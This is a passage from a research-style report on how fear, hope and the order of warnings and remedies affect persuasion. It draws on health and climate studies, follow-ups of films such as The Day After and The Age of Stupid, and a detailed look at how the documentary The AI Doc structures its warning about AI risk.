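This result may be compatible with Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that self-efficacy information, in which they included instructions, added little, because they pooled intentions with behaviour. A plan probably helps most when people already intend to act but might otherwise never do so, so an average dominated by intentions could miss its value. Boster and Mongeau's *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (1984), an early meta-analysis, offers some support for this. It reviews three experiments by Leventhal and colleagues, with about 700 people in total. Their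 results were inconsistent on whether specific instructions increased fear's effect on attitudes, and any such increases were small.

In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, fear appeals had a larger average effect when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than when they recommended something people have to keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). Asking readers to send a single letter therefore looks better than asking for years of involvement in politics. But sending a letter doesn't protect the sender the way getting vaccinated protects the recipient, so the writer must also give readers reason to think that letters can influence a law.

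### Before or after the danger

A writer who has a believable remedy and a clear task must still decide where to put them. Researchers have studied this since at least 1966, when Leventhal and Singer placed recommendations before, within or after frightening material. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes their work as a test of how the order changes the fear produced by material of different intensities. Boster and Mongeau list the study among four in which a second variable changed how much extra fear a more frightening message caused. The correlations for these effects were no higher than 0.19, so each effect accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in people's fear.

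Researchers disagree about whether calming people down at the end of a message makes it more persuasive. In *The role of fear in persuasion* (2004), both the rise in people's fear and its peak predicted persuasion, but the later decline had no discernible effect. In Dillard and colleagues' 2017 study of bowel cancer screening, however, persuasion was associated with fear that rose and then fell. If the 2004 result is right, the relief from a remedy that comes last would neither help nor hurt persuasion, provided that the threat had already frightened people.

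Keller (1999), in *Converting the unconverted*, suggested that the best order depends on the audience. In two experiments, people who already followed the advice responded best when the message gave the consequences before the recommendations, which is the usual order, and when it was more frightening. Those who did not follow the advice, whom Keller calls the unconverted, responded better when the recommendations came first or when the message was less frightening.

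Keller also investigated why. Unconverted people who received the recommendations first, or a milder message, felt more at risk and thought the consequences more serious. They also had more faith in the remedy and in their ability to follow it, and were less likely to dispute the message. Keller attributes this to less discounting, in which people protect themselves from an unwelcome message by deciding that it is exaggerated or irrelevant to them. People have more reason to do this when they encounter the frightening part without knowing of a remedy.

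The explanation is plausible, but the groups may have been small. Tannenbaum and colleagues list two of Keller's samples, both of women. More frightening material lowered intentions by 0.68 standard deviations among 27 women who did not use condoms and raised them by 0.66 among 34 who used them regularly. By a rough calculation, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.7. The difference between the groups is large enough to take seriously, but it concerns the level of fear, and detecting an effect of order would require at least as much data. The women had also chosen whether to use condoms, so the two groups probably differed in other ways.

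Later work gives Keller's result limited support. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Brown and West also found that the better order varied, but with the message. The usual order worked better for a message that caused little distress, while putting the remedy first worked better for a very distressing one, apparently because people were less inclined to look away. Hall, Bishop and Marteau found that order made no difference to how far an anti-smoking message strengthened people's intention to stop. Those people were presumably still smoking, and therefore unconverted, so Keller's account would predict that putting the remedy first works better. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* also reports its own experiment, which found no effect of order, and notes that many others have not found one either.

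The slight and mostly non-significant advantage of Peinado's hope-then-threat video leans Keller's way, since most of the students who watched it were unconverted.

Keller's account and Brown and West's both suggest that a warning about AI should mention the remedy early, because few readers have ever done anything about the danger and the deaths of billions of people are an extremely distressing subject. The best order is less clear for readers who are already worried but have never written to a politician. They accept the threat, as Keller's converted group did, but they don't yet follow the advice.

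Hall, Bishop and Marteau found that people remembered more about the danger when it came first, and more about coping with it when that came first. If an essay's main purpose is to leave readers with one thing to do, this is a modest reason to name it near the beginning. The writer can repeat it at the end, when readers are about to put the essay down and might do it.

### What the author believes

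Myrick told Penn State that adding hope may be more ethical as well as more persuasive, because "you don't just want to leave people in a state of fear". That is a good reason to offer a remedy, but only one the author believes in. The ending should not make the danger seem smaller, or the remedy more certain, than the author thinks it is.

A writer can break this rule without saying anything false. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, some students read that a vaccine was 60 per cent effective at preventing infection and 100 per cent effective at preventing severe illness. A real campaign for such a vaccine could quote only the second figure, and many people would conclude that they could not catch the disease. Similarly, someone writing about AI could report that testers found nine out of ten known faults and not mention the faults that nobody knows how to look for.

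Putting the hopeful part last can also mislead readers. If an essay describes billions of deaths and then closes with a paragraph about safety tests, readers will assume that the tests would prevent those deaths. Suppose the author thinks tests would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 15 (the numbers are invented). That is an enormous benefit and well worth a letter, but most of the danger would remain, and the author should make this clear at the end.

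Being candid about a remedy's limits may make a message less persuasive. In an experiment on condoms and HIV by Smerecnik and Ruiter, included in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, more frightening material raised people's intentions by 0.76 standard deviations when the message said that condoms prevent infection. When it said that infection is possible even with a condom, the effect was −0.19. Each comparison included only 30 people, and Bigsby and Albarracín's larger collection is less discouraging. Across 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on its own remedy, fear appeals still had an average effect of 0.23, which was not significantly different from the effect of messages that didn't address whether the remedy works.

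People can feel hope about an outcome that is only possible, so an honest message can still end with hope. A writer could say, "Safety tests would miss some dangers, but they would catch others that companies now have little reason to look for, and a law could require the tests within a year."

The rule applies equally to authors who want their readers to stay afraid. If someone who has written a warning about AI comes to believe that the danger has fallen, they should tell readers, even though some will then feel less need to act.

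## What lasts after the message ends

A film about AI catastrophe could leave viewers shaken, make them intend to send a letter to a politician, get them talking about AI at work, or lead them to send the letter. Most experiments so far have measured feelings and intentions, usually within minutes of the message. Filmmakers and essayists who address catastrophe mostly care about talk and behaviour, which come later.

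The four don't always change together. In Leventhal's tetanus experiment, more fear strengthened people's intentions but didn't affect who got the injection. In Peinado's one-week follow-up, students who saw a negative ending had talked more, although they intended to avoid texting about as much as other students did. The Polish pedestrians who agreed to a favour just after a false alarm acted without having planned to.

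Several researchers have followed up with people who watched well-known films about catastrophe. These films are much longer than the messages in most experiments, and people usually chose to watch them. The films end in very different ways, but none of the researchers varied the ending.

### Willing viewers

*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), in which former US vice-president Al Gore lectures on global warming, ends hopefully. Gore argues that people already have what they need to solve the problem, and the closing credits suggest things viewers can do.

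*"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) reports two studies, one of cinema-goers and one of students, in which the film had those three effects. But according to an article in The Conversation, viewers' willingness had not necessarily led to action when they were surveyed again about a month later. The article also mentions a Pew survey in which the share of Americans who blamed global warming on human activity rose from 41 to 50 per cent in the months after the film's release. Nobody knows how much of that rise was due to the film.

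*The Age of Stupid* (2009) is much bleaker. It takes place in 2055, after climate change has devastated the world, and an old man watches footage from 2008 and asks why people didn't save themselves. The catastrophe has happened before the film begins, so his story can't end with a rescue. The footage shows a few people cutting their emissions, but the film does not directly tell viewers what to do. (Many early screenings came with a pack of suggestions, so some viewers got a remedy on paper.)

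Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema immediately before and after the film, and 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, reports a final survey about 15 months after the screenings, which 104 people completed. These are the percentages of those 104 who agreed with each statement (wording shortened).

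| Statement | Before | Just after | 10–14 weeks | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel motivated to do something | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| I can do something to stop it getting worse | 89.2 | 94.1 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| It's worth lobbying politicians | 89.1 | 88.3 | 83.7 | 79.9 |
| I do as much as I can | 66.0 | 52.0 | 60.2 | 64.5 |

Right after the film, people agreed more strongly that they felt motivated, but the percentages don't fully show this because almost everyone already felt motivated beforehand. By the survey 10 to 14 weeks later, that extra motivation had faded, and so had the stronger belief that they could do something.

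Belief in lobbying fell below its starting level. Howell suggests this was because a scandal over British politicians' expenses broke between the screenings and the first follow-up. If so, the news affected viewers' opinions of political action more than the film did, and the same could happen with an AI film that ends by asking people to write to a politician.

The film also made people less satisfied with their own efforts, but that feeling faded too. By the final survey, the number of people who thought they were doing all they could had nearly returned to its level before the film, though people reported about as many climate-friendly actions as they had a year earlier.

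Flying provides the clearest comparison of intentions with behaviour, because the film criticises it heavily. At the first follow-up, 20 of the 104 said that the film had led them to plan holidays without flying that year. Nine of them flew anyway, and Howell calculated from the whole group's answers that about ten would have flown if their plans had made no difference. People who had other reasons for planning not to fly were more likely to keep to their plans. But with only 20 people, this comparison could have missed the effect if the film had stopped three or four of them from flying.

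The film's bleakness doesn't seem to have stopped its audience from acting. Immediately after watching, about one viewer in nine described its message as depressing or doubted that people could do enough. Howell found that viewers who thought the message depressing did not take significantly less action afterwards. But the audience was unusually committed, and 62 per cent had given money to a climate campaign group in the previous year. People who had never thought about climate change might have reacted differently.

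### What viewers credit to a film

At the first follow-up, many of the 162 viewers who replied said the film had changed what they did. Forty-five said it had led them to try, or try harder, to raise awareness among people they knew. Twenty had sent a message to a politician, 12 had attended a rally outside the Scottish parliament, and seven were actively involved in a campaign group.

These figures may overstate the film's effect, because people are poor judges of why they do things. A year later, viewers gave the film credit for more of their behaviour than before. For many of the actions, at least half of those who now credited the film had earlier said they were doing it for some other reason. People who already composted their food waste are unlikely to have begun doing so more because of a film they had seen months before. Howell concludes that the reasons people give for their behaviour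 may not be reliable.

The share of the final group who were trying to raise awareness, for any reason, also fell, from 89 to 78 per cent between the two follow-ups. This was the largest fall for any action on the list. Most of the household habits changed little.

The study had no control group. Howell explains that one would have been hard to arrange because it would have required similar people who agreed not to see the film for 15 months. Without one, the return to earlier levels of motivation is ambiguous. The film may have had no lasting effect, or it may have kept up motivation that would otherwise have fallen.

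### A bleak film on national television

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, describes its final image, in which a dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his home while a stranger comforts him. The text that follows, as quoted by Brewminate, expresses the hope that the film will inspire nations "to find the means to avert the fateful day", but offers no remedy.

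For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before *The Day After* was broadcast and again after it. In the second survey, people had less faith in their own political efficacy, thought their chances of surviving a nuclear war were lower, and had less desire to survive one. Yet they were more likely to intend to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. This is evidence against Steyaert's (1985) prediction that viewers would become less inclined to try to stop nuclear war because the film would frighten them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. The extended parallel process model would lead to much the same prediction as Steyaert's.

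So people can feel less capable and still form stronger intentions. This gives some support to ending on the threat, though the survey doesn't establish that the ending was responsible. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film and so can't have been directly affected by its last scene. Schofield and Pavelchak think the controversy around the film contributed to its impact.

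*The Day After* may also have attracted people who were already inclined to act. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch. It found no effect of watching on attitudes or behaviour.

Some viewers acted at once. Overpeck reports that the White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them, and that more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, where part of the film takes place. Anti-nuclear groups had spent months preparing viewing parties, discussion guides and events, so people who wanted to do something had somewhere to go. The film alone doesn't account for what they did.

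Public opinion changed much less. One poll found no change in support for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Another found that, after watching, more people supported President Reagan's nuclear policies and more thought nuclear war unlikely.

One possible reason is that the network followed the film immediately with a live discussion, which opened with the secretary of state, George Shultz. He told viewers that the United States had nuclear weapons only to make sure that nobody used them, and that the government wanted to reduce their number. People who kept watching therefore went from dread to official reassurance. The makers of an AI documentary could face the same problem if a broadcaster followed it with an interview with the head of an AI company.

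The Connecticut dissertation also includes an experiment that measured political activism on nuclear arms. People received a message designed to frighten them, to increase their sense of efficacy or only to inform them. Fear increased activism among women and decreased it among men. Researchers should repeat the experiment before campaigners rely on its result.

### A cheap act and a costly one

Experiments with random assignment can separate a message's effect from the kind of people who choose to see it. The largest one here, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), involved 59,440 people in 63 countries. It compared 11 messages and exercises with a control group given a passage from *Great Expectations*.

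One of the 11 was meant to arouse negative emotion. It told people that climate change was happening faster than scientists had expected, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface" of what could happen.

Afterwards, everyone rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate tip on social media. They could then get real trees planted by doing the tedious task of searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

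| Outcome | What worked best | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making its effects feel close to home | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read as an adult | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share | The negative-emotion message | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | Nothing | None |

The negative-emotion message was by far the best at making people willing to share, but it also reduced the number of trees they planted. Gloom would have looked very effective if the researchers had measured only sharing, and discouraging if they had measured only trees.

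People were offering to pass on a tip rather than the gloom itself. The tip said that giving up meat and dairy for two meals a day could cut food-related emissions by 60 per cent, and called this an easy way to fight climate change. The instructions for the tree task likewise described planting trees as one of the best ways to combat the problem. In both cases, people encountered the threat first and then something they could do about it. They were more willing to share the tip, which took a click, and less willing to do the tree task, which took several minutes of concentration.

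The difference may have more to do with time than with despair. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who had expected a 15-minute survey may have wanted to finish. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some messages still reduced planting, while five others appeared to increase it. That adjustment is only a rough guide, because people partly chose how long to spend on a message. Planting a tree may also have seemed pointless to people who had just read about such an enormous danger.

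People who were willing to share also planted more trees, and this was true within every group. But people who care about the climate tend to do both, so the correlation doesn't mean that a message that increases sharing will also increase planting.

The negative-emotion message also appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, even though it made some sceptics more willing to share. A frightening AI film could likewise spread widely online while losing support among the people its makers most need to persuade.

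Even the sharing result is based on what people said they would do, and it excludes the third of participants who did not use social media. In a linked study, neither academics nor the general public could accurately predict how the messages would affect tree planting.

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* describes another tournament, which tested 17 strategies for getting people to share climate information and take action in daily life. Everyday action of this kind has no close equivalent for AI.

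### Empathy without action

Stories might do better than frightening facts if they made people care about those who will live with the consequences. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, for which they published their predictions and planned analysis in advance. The final sample was 1,654 American parents. Some read plain reports of two possible futures in 2050, one in which the public had supported climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. Others read AI-generated letters describing the same two futures, written as if by either a stranger or their own child as an adult.

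| Result | Reports | Letters from a stranger | Letters from their child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people in 2050 (out of 7) | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.81 |
| Support for the policies (out of 7) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.73 |
| Gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity | 46% | 50% | 51% |

The letters clearly increased empathy, but they made no detectable difference to policy support or donations. The result for donations is less discouraging than the one for policy support, because the letters may have helped a little. The margins of error allow for an increase in donations of up to nine or ten percentage points.

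The experiment also shows how misleading an indirect effect can be. Letters from a stranger had an overall effect of only −0.01 points on support for the policies, despite an apparent gain of 0.33 points through empathy. The letters raised empathy by 0.63 points, and each extra point of empathy went with 0.52 points more support; the apparent gain is the product of the two. A direct effect of −0.31 points cancelled nearly all of it.

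One possible reason is that the letters made the good future seem less likely. Its average likelihood rating was 4.70 out of 7 after the reports, but 4.29 after letters from a stranger and 4.40 after letters from a child. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that presenting contrasting futures together may make the good one seem less achievable, but the reports contrasted the same futures. The letters' details may have been the problem. They described butterflies in a former dustbowl and renewable energy so cheap that fossil fuels seemed bizarre, which readers may have found lovely but not quite believable. Hope requires a believable chance of success, so a writer who ends on a glowing picture of life with safe AI runs the same risk.

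The researchers excluded the 32 per cent of otherwise eligible parents who did not read both futures. The final groups contained about 660 readers of the reports but only 514 and 480 readers of the letters, which suggests that more people gave up on the letters. Those who finished the letters may have been unusually interested, which would probably make the letters look better than they were.

The experiment can't show whether the good future should come first or last, because parents chose the order themselves, and those who read the bad news first may already have differed from the others.

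### What a follow-up can reveal about order

*An Inconvenient Truth* ends with things viewers can do, *The Age of Stupid* looks back from a ruined world, and *The Day After* ends with a dying man. Researchers found stronger willingness or intentions to act after all three, but little firm evidence of lasting action. These similar results don't show whether the endings mattered, because the films dealt with different dangers and reached different audiences, and the researchers asked different questions.

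Following up with viewers of a single film can show how long a change lasts, especially with a control group, but it can't show how the order of the scenes contributed. Among the experiments described so far, only Peinado's reversed the order of fear and hope and then checked on people later, and its follow-up ended after a week.

If the mood at the end of a film has mostly faded within ten weeks, as the follow-ups suggest, it can't keep people active for years by itself. The ending could still matter if it led people to do something in the first few days, such as joining a group that later kept them involved. Researchers may need to survey viewers more than once to see this, because a survey on the first evening can't show whether people stayed involved, and one a year later might miss how they got involved.

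Political acts are also uncommon, so a study needs a large audience to detect whether a message's ending affects them. About 12 per cent of the 162 viewers in Howell's first follow-up said the film had led them to contact a politician. If half of those viewers had seen a version with a different ending, the margin of error on the difference would have been about ten percentage points. The better ending would have had to nearly double the share of viewers who contacted a politician before anyone could be confident that it worked.

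## How AI documentaries, talks and essays order warning and possibility

Most of the messages in the experiments change direction once. A full-length work about AI can change direction many times, and its makers also have to choose who delivers the bad news, who delivers the good news and what to ask of the audience at the end. The makers of *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) have explained their choices in unusual detail. Their 104-minute documentary premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026, opened in American cinemas in March and was on Netflix by September.

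### A father goes looking for hope

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed the film with Charlie Tyrell. Roher began work on it in 2023, around the time he and his wife learned they were having a baby. Ostrovsky explains in *'I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?'* (2026) that the baby gave Roher a way to approach a subject that had seemed almost impossibly large. Roher became the main character, and viewers follow him from one group of experts to the next. This outline draws on interviews with the filmmakers and on *Movie Review*, by the AI blogger Zvi.

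| Part | What happens | Roher's mood |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Roher falls in love, discovers AI and starts to worry | Amused, then alarmed |
| The danger | Researchers explain how AI could kill everyone | Terrified |
| The promise | Optimists describe cured diseases and easier lives | Relieved |
| The race | Critics describe present harms, and others explain why no company will slow down alone | Torn |
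| The chief executives | The heads of three AI companies answer his questions | Not reassured |
| First ending | Pictures of babies suggest that people will cope | Comforted |
| Real ending | Roher asks viewers to help change course | Anxious but hopeful |

In Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, the producer Jonathan Wang sums up most of the film's sequence as "this is bad. Oh no, it's good. Actually, it's both", followed by "Therefore, what?" He says this order follows what the team went through while learning about AI. The Center campaigns for tighter control of technology, and its co-founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin host the podcast and appear in the film, so they are not neutral about it. The conversation is still a good guide to what the producers intended.

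The editors decided early on not to open the film with fear. Daysha Broadway, who cut about 22 versions of the opening, explains in Art of the Cut's *The AI Doc* that some of the first interviews were very dark. Broadway wanted people to laugh first, because laughter lowers their guard and lets them cry later. One version showed expectant couples bickering, and although that scene was cut, the light tone remained. Another editor, Davis Coombe, held back the news of Lindy's pregnancy to shock viewers.

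This is close to Nabi's suggested sequence of humour, sadness and hope, though Noland's test of that sequence couldn't show whether the jokes helped. In *The AI Doc* the jokes also have to stop at some point. The filmmakers had planned a playful animation about the race between AI companies, but they replaced it with news footage, partly because they wanted viewers to take the stakes seriously by then. (They were also running out of money for animation.)

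### Would you have a child now?

Roher asks the experts whether they would have children today. KVCR News' *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a clip of two researchers who worry about extinction answering him. Dan Hendrycks wants to get through "this critical period" first. Eliezer Yudkowsky would want a family "in some other world than this world".

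The question about having children is clever. A viewer may not know what to make of an expert who puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent, but someone who has put off having children plainly takes the danger seriously. The answers are still weak evidence about AI, since people put off having children for many reasons. Zvi, who thinks the danger is real, disagrees with those who would wait and believes that children are better off having lived, whatever happens later.

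After these interviews Roher goes home and tells his pregnant wife, Lindy, everything, and she tells him to go and find hope. Zvi admires how openly Roher does this, and reads the next part as a search for a way to stop panicking, whether or not the good news is true. Mood management theory would predict that a frightened audience looks for the same thing, and Roher's search gives them a reason to keep watching.

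The optimists mostly offer reassurance and pictures of a good future. Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, points out that technology has improved people's lives before. Others promise personal tutors, cures and freedom from dull work. None of this depends on anything the audience does. Zvi complains that the optimists hardly argue, and Screen Daily's reviewer did not find Roher's relief convincing.

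The two groups also differ in standing. Ostrovsky finds the contrast disconcerting. Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, a pioneer of modern AI and one of ChatGPT's inventors all fear catastrophe, whereas LinkedIn's founder and a physicist who became famous on Twitter are among the optimists. A viewer may therefore leave more frightened than hopeful because the worried speakers seem more credible, and might have left just as frightened if the optimists had come first.

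Roher then returns to the bad news. He hears that the benefits and dangers come from the same technology, and that companies and countries are racing to build it. Finally he climbs what the film calls "anxiety mountain" to question the chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took part. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, and Elon Musk agreed but never appeared.

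Altman's plan is to build a model, test it carefully, release it gradually and take the next step if it proves safe. Viewers who hoped for more will be disappointed. Ted Tremper, another producer, told Ostrovsky that this disappointment is deliberate, because the film is meant to show that even the people at the top have no plan. Coombe says the interviews took so long to arrange that the editors saved them for late in the film, when the audience would be waiting for answers.

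Fortune (2026) compares the result to an emotional seesaw, and Nonfics' *The AI Doc* reports that Roher admits the film has swung like a pendulum.

### The babies and the call to action

Roher first appears to end the film with a montage of babies, which the reviewer in Reviews on Reels' *The AI Doc* (2026) takes as a tribute to human resilience and to how people have adapted before. But Kojder reports in *Movie Review* (2026) that Lindy trashes this ending and pushes for a call to action. Roher then ends the film differently, by asking viewers to call their members of Congress, support an international treaty and follow a link to learn more.

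So the film contains both kinds of ending that earlier experiments failed to distinguish. The babies reassure viewers that people have always coped and will presumably cope again. The call to action offers hope only if somebody acts. The filmmakers have Lindy reject the first and demand the second, siding with people who fear that comfort makes an audience complacent, but they still end on hope. Zvi wonders whether Roher ever meant to end the film with the babies.

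Stories of surviving past catastrophes can be comforting, but they are weak evidence about a danger that could kill everyone, because people can only look back on catastrophes that somebody survived. In Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, Roher describes a scene in which he breaks down in front of his parents, who remind him that people have always lived with some threat of apocalypse. His family's own story is restorative and very moving. His grandfather was deported to Auschwitz at 14, was the only one of his family to survive, and later raised a family in Canada.

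From the point where the optimists appear, *The AI Doc* loosely resembles Peinado's hope-then-threat video, the one that most encouraged students to talk about texting while driving. Viewers hear good news, then worse news, then advice. But *The AI Doc* also puts a long threat section before the good news, and its advice is about laws and treaties rather than phone use.

Accounts differ on how much direction viewers get at the end of the film. Daniel Kwan, one of the film's producers, describes a fourth act that lists many ways to get involved. The reviewer for Reviews on Reels, writing in February, thought the closest thing to a call to action was the idea that people must hold those at the top to account. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, came away thinking that people need to talk about AI more and press those in power for guardrails. Silverstein (2026), in *"The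 AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, remembers the film ending with a question about what we are going to do.

All three saw the film at or soon after Sundance, and the filmmakers may have changed the ending before March. Or perhaps a list of suggestions is hard to remember. In Leventhal's tetanus experiment, a specific plan helped people to act, but a plan that a professional reviewer can't recall a few days later is unlikely to help.

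### Critics and other viewers

*The AI Doc* (2026) has 49 favourable reviews out of 57 on Apple TV, which shows that critics liked the film but not that it changed their beliefs about AI.

The reactions are more useful as clues to what might go wrong. In the review *The AI Doc*, DiCristino (2026) calls the "Write your congressperson" ending naive and says that Roher's optimism never feels earned. DiCristino concludes that viewers can do nothing, because they lost the race before they knew they were in it. The extended parallel process model would predict this response from someone who accepts the threat but doesn't believe in the remedy.

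Film Festival Today's *SXSW Review* (2026) is more favorable. Its reviewer also thought that a dose of hope had been tacked on at the end, but welcomed Harris and Raskin's insistence that people are not yet helpless. The two reviewers disagree about whether the task is worth doing. Moving the hopeful part earlier might have addressed their shared complaint that it arrives suddenly, but DiCristino would probably still have wanted to know why a letter to Congress should work.

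Kojder hopes that viewers will hold executives and leaders to account, then admits that this seems too optimistic and suggests that people might stop using AI. Roher did something similar when he cancelled his ChatGPT subscription after OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon. Both actions appeal partly because a person can take them alone in a few minutes, and enough cancellations might influence a company. But cancelling doesn't protect a person from an AI catastrophe. A filmmaker who asks for political action should expect some viewers to take a private step like these instead.

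Other viewers finished the film looking for something to do. Murray (2026) felt changed for the better by the film but did not know what changes to make. In a discussion of the film transcribed by Cockatoo, one viewer wondered "now what can I do?", while another felt excited about the future and less scared. Kwan also recalls a journalist who saw the film and kept repeating, "It's over, man." Kwan told the journalist to trust the process.

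These viewers saw the same parts in the same order and left with hope, despair or a question. They may have arrived with different opinions, but nobody asked them beforehand. Zvi lists people on opposite sides of the AI debate who praised the film, and thinks each side got what it most wanted. That could help the film reach people who would avoid a one-sided warning, or it could mean that many viewers don't change their minds.

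Nobody seems to have published a survey of viewers before and after *The AI Doc*. Kwan says strangers at the filmmakers' test screenings were glad to have watched in a full cinema, but gives no figures, and enjoying the company doesn't mean they were persuaded. Still, their reaction suggests that watching with others may help frightened viewers when the film ends, because they can talk to someone right away. The journalist watched alone and wished for somebody to talk to afterwards.

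### Does the truth lie in the middle?

The linguist Emily Bender appears in the film and strongly dislikes it. She agreed to take part in the hope that Roher would make sense of the arguments about AI for his audience. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026), Muldowney and Bender write that he believes whoever he is talking to and checks nothing, and conclude that he has instead given hype a story designed to "tug at heartstrings and fan a sense of urgency".

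Part of their criticism is about order. Roher appears to consult people who fear catastrophe, then optimists, then a new group who can help him navigate between the two. But many of the clips in the third part come from interviews that viewers have already seen, so the people who seem to reconcile the extremes are often the same people who expressed them earlier.

The editors' account partly supports the filmmakers. The filmmakers went back to their most important interviewees several times, so some of the later remarks may have come later. Rearranging interviews is also normal in a documentary. But Coombe acknowledges that many shots of Roher's reactions come from other moments in the same interviews, although the best ones are genuine, so the editors partly created the fear and relief that guide the audience. Zvi, by contrast, thought the film worked because Roher's anxiety was so obviously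 real. Both can be right, since Roher may have felt everything he shows, but in a different order.

This matters more for a film about changing one's mind than for a lecture. When a lecturer puts the threat before the remedy, nobody assumes he learned about them in that order. Roher's audience has good reason to assume that the film follows the order in which he learned about them, and may trust the middle position because he seems to have reached it by hearing everyone out.

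Putting a middle position last doesn't make it more likely to be true. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) calls the film an "Unproductive Both-Sides Documentary" in its headline. Harris, who is far more worried than the reviewers who wanted sharper questions about wealth or the environment, also sees a problem with weighing the two sides equally. Harris points out that cancer drugs designed by AI don't stop a bioweapon, but a bioweapon could destroy the society that would have used the drugs. If so, a viewer can't simply subtract the dangers from the benefits.

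Muldowney and Bender go further and reject both extremes. They think people who predict catastrophe and people who predict paradise both overestimate what AI can do, and that a position between the two still overestimates it. They prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch that traces the field's links with eugenics and covers its environmental damage and exploitative labour. AI's rapid progress since then has made their criticism of these predictions harder to defend, but they are still right that a director decides where the middle will be by choosing which two groups to put first.

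### The director is still scared

In October 2026, more than six months after the film opened in cinemas, Roher gave two interviews to promote it. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said "I'm really scared" and that he struggled to keep what he had learned apart from the rest of his life. A few days later, RadioWest introduced him by saying the film had made him feel better "and also worse".

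This doesn't necessarily make the hopeful ending dishonest. Roher defines apocaloptimism in Toronto Life as "the discipline of acknowledging awe and anxiety simultaneously", and a person can be very frightened and still hope. He had also seen more bad news by October, including a series of AI-driven hacks. But the subtitle presents the film as the story of how somebody *became* an apocaloptimist, so a viewer could reasonably think Roher had come to terms with the danger by the end. If he hadn't, the last few minutes should make that clear.

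Roher's experience also bears on the idea that hope needs to replace fear before people will act. He was still afraid after about three years with this material, but he finished the film and travelled to talk about it. Tremper became interim director of the Creators' Coalition on AI, which he and his colleagues set up to help the film industry deal with the technology. But these people have Oscars, money and famous friends, and they could see an obvious use for their skills. An ordinary viewer may feel just as afraid and have no clear way to act on it.

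Raskin similarly suggests on the Center's podcast that sometimes "depression or despondency is agency with nowhere to go". He argues that one teacher or lawyer may be able to do little, but all the teachers or all the lawyers together would be powerful. This appeal to collective efficacy is more specific than telling everyone that the future is in their hands. It would be more convincing with an example of a profession that had already won something.

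### Tasks for after the film

The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* is a web page for people who have finished the film and are wondering "what now?" It offers a discussion guide, a report called the AI Roadmap and an invitation to join a campaign called the Human Movement. It also lists seven principles and has a donation request near the bottom.

The Center gives reasons to think some of the principles could work. It argues that drug companies can't skip safety trials and carmakers can't ignore recalls, so AI companies should face the same standards. It could have said more about what those rules achieved. Other principles are much vaguer. For example, readers who agree that "AI power should be balanced in society" still don't know which law to support.

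When the film reached Netflix, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) asked supporters to watch it, share it with five people and host a screening. These tasks are clear and easy to check off. The Center hopes that wider understanding will create enough public pressure to change laws. The first step seems achievable, but given the tree-planting result in Vlasceanu and colleagues' climate study, a campaign can't assume that people who share a film will also call Congress. In Wang's account, Tremper calls the film a "first date", which suggests the producers mainly wanted people to come back for more.

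A viewer who searches for answers may also find *The AI Doc: Your Questions Answered* (2026), a guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants an international ban on AI smarter than people. The guide starts with how fast AI is improving, then explains why developers can't reliably control what they build, and discusses solutions only at the end.

The guide is much bleaker than the film about half-measures. The film recommends a narrow path between racing ahead and shutting everything down, whereas MIRI thinks that, with present knowledge, humanity could not survive superintelligence. MIRI agrees that companies are negligent about testing, but holds that even excellent tests would leave everyone in extreme danger, because nobody can reliably test how an AI would behave once it became far more capable. Someone who believes this could not honestly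 end the AI warning at the start of this report with safety tests without adding that they would be nowhere near enough.

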